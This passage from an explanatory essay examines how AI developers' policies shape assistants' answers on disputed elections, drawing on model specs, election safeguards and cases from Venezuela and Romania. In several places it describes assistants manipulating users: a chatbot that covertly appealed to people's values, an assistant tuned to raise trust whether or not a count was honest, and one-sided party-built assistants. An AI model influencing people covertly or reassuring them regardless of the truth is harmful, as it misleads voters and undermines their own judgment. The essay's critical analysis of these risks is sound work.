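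OpenAI replaced this document on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a version organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), these include honesty, which means being truthful about what the model knows and is unsure of, and human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and considered them similar in philosophy and practice.

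OpenAI now shows the Associated Press's vote counts in ChatGPT. In 2024, it sent people elsewhere for them. OpenAI also says in its election policy that officials "remain the authority on voting rules and certified results". Deferring to officials works in the United States and Brazil at present, but the policy makes no exception for officials who certify a false result.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be even-handed on political subjects while remaining accurate. It tells Claude to represent several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus", which implies that a settled factual question does not need two sides. Anthropic wrote another passage to help Claude decide which requests to refuse, but it could also help with disputed elections. It asks whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections and a free press can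 hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Venezuela's council fails all three tests. Romania is harder to judge because the court announced its decision openly but relied partly on evidence from the intelligence services.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test for political balance in which a model scores badly if it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. That is reasonable for a question about taxes, but a model that applied the same standard to the 2020 result would give a false claim as much space as the evidence against it. The page does not say that Anthropic uses the test this way.

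Google and xAI have published much less about disputed results. In June 2026 Tech Policy Press reported that Google promised links to official sources in its election policy but did not discuss political bias. Gemini and Google Search's AI Mode had begun to answer election questions, while ordinary Google searches did not, so Google was using two of the four policies at once. xAI had no clear election policy, and Tech Policy Press cited a report that xAI's assistant would readily endorse candidates.

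These defaults do not cover every product built on the same models. OpenAI's 2025 document allowed a business to have the model argue one side of a political question, and noted that users might not know this. Anthropic lets businesses switch off balanced answers for debate practice. Both companies ban deceptive uses, but a political party could probably still build an assistant that presents only its own side of a disputed count.

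### Should companies try to build trust in elections?

Supporters of using assistants this way can point out that the companies have no neutral option, because millions of people will ask who won and whether anyone cheated, and refusing to answer also affects what they believe. Election officials have accurate information but struggle to get sceptics to read it, whereas an assistant can provide it when someone asks. Anthropic argues that models which answer accurately and impartially "can be a positive force for the democratic process". On this view, a company is no more an arbiter than an encyclopedia is, because courts and election officials decide the result and the assistant explains their decision.

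Critics object that an assistant, unlike an encyclopedia, can adapt its argument to each reader. A few companies could influence how tens of millions of people see the same dispute, and voters cannot remove those companies if they get it wrong. An assistant's mistakes are also harder to spot than an encyclopedia's, because they are scattered across private conversations.

Companies also depend on governments. Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" bars federal agencies from buying systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", and his AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology, according to Fortune (2025). A company that wants government contracts may hesitate to let its assistant contradict a president who claims to have won. Even neutral help can be risky. Tech Policy Press notes that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, gave money to election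 offices in 2020, and that Trump later threatened him with prison. These pressures make assistants less likely to challenge a government that has stolen an election, which is when users would most need them to.

Much of this dispute depends on the company's goal. An assistant trained to raise trust will do so whether or not the count was honest, while one trained to be accurate should raise trust after a sound election and lower it after a fraudulent one. A company could test for this by having people discuss both kinds of election with the assistant, without telling it which were sound, and measuring whether their beliefs moved towards the truth in each case. Anthropic's published election tests measure balance, obedience to its rules and how often Claude searches the web, so they would not detect an assistant that reassured people even when the count was fraudulent.

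An assistant can manipulate people even when everything it says is true. Anthropic's constitution treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing to them. The chatbot in *Dialogues on Democracy* that secretly appealed to people's values would fail that test even though it was arguing for the truth. If such a method became public during a disputed count, a losing candidate could cite it, with some justification, as proof that technology companies were manipulating voters.

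The objection to companies as arbiters is strongest when facts can't settle the dispute. Romanians could agree on how many votes Georgescu received and how his videos spread, and still disagree about whether the court had protected the election or taken it away from the voters. An assistant can explain the ruling, the evidence the court cited and the criticism from Lasconi and the Venice Commission. If it also told millions of Romanians which side was right, its developer would be taking part in the dispute.
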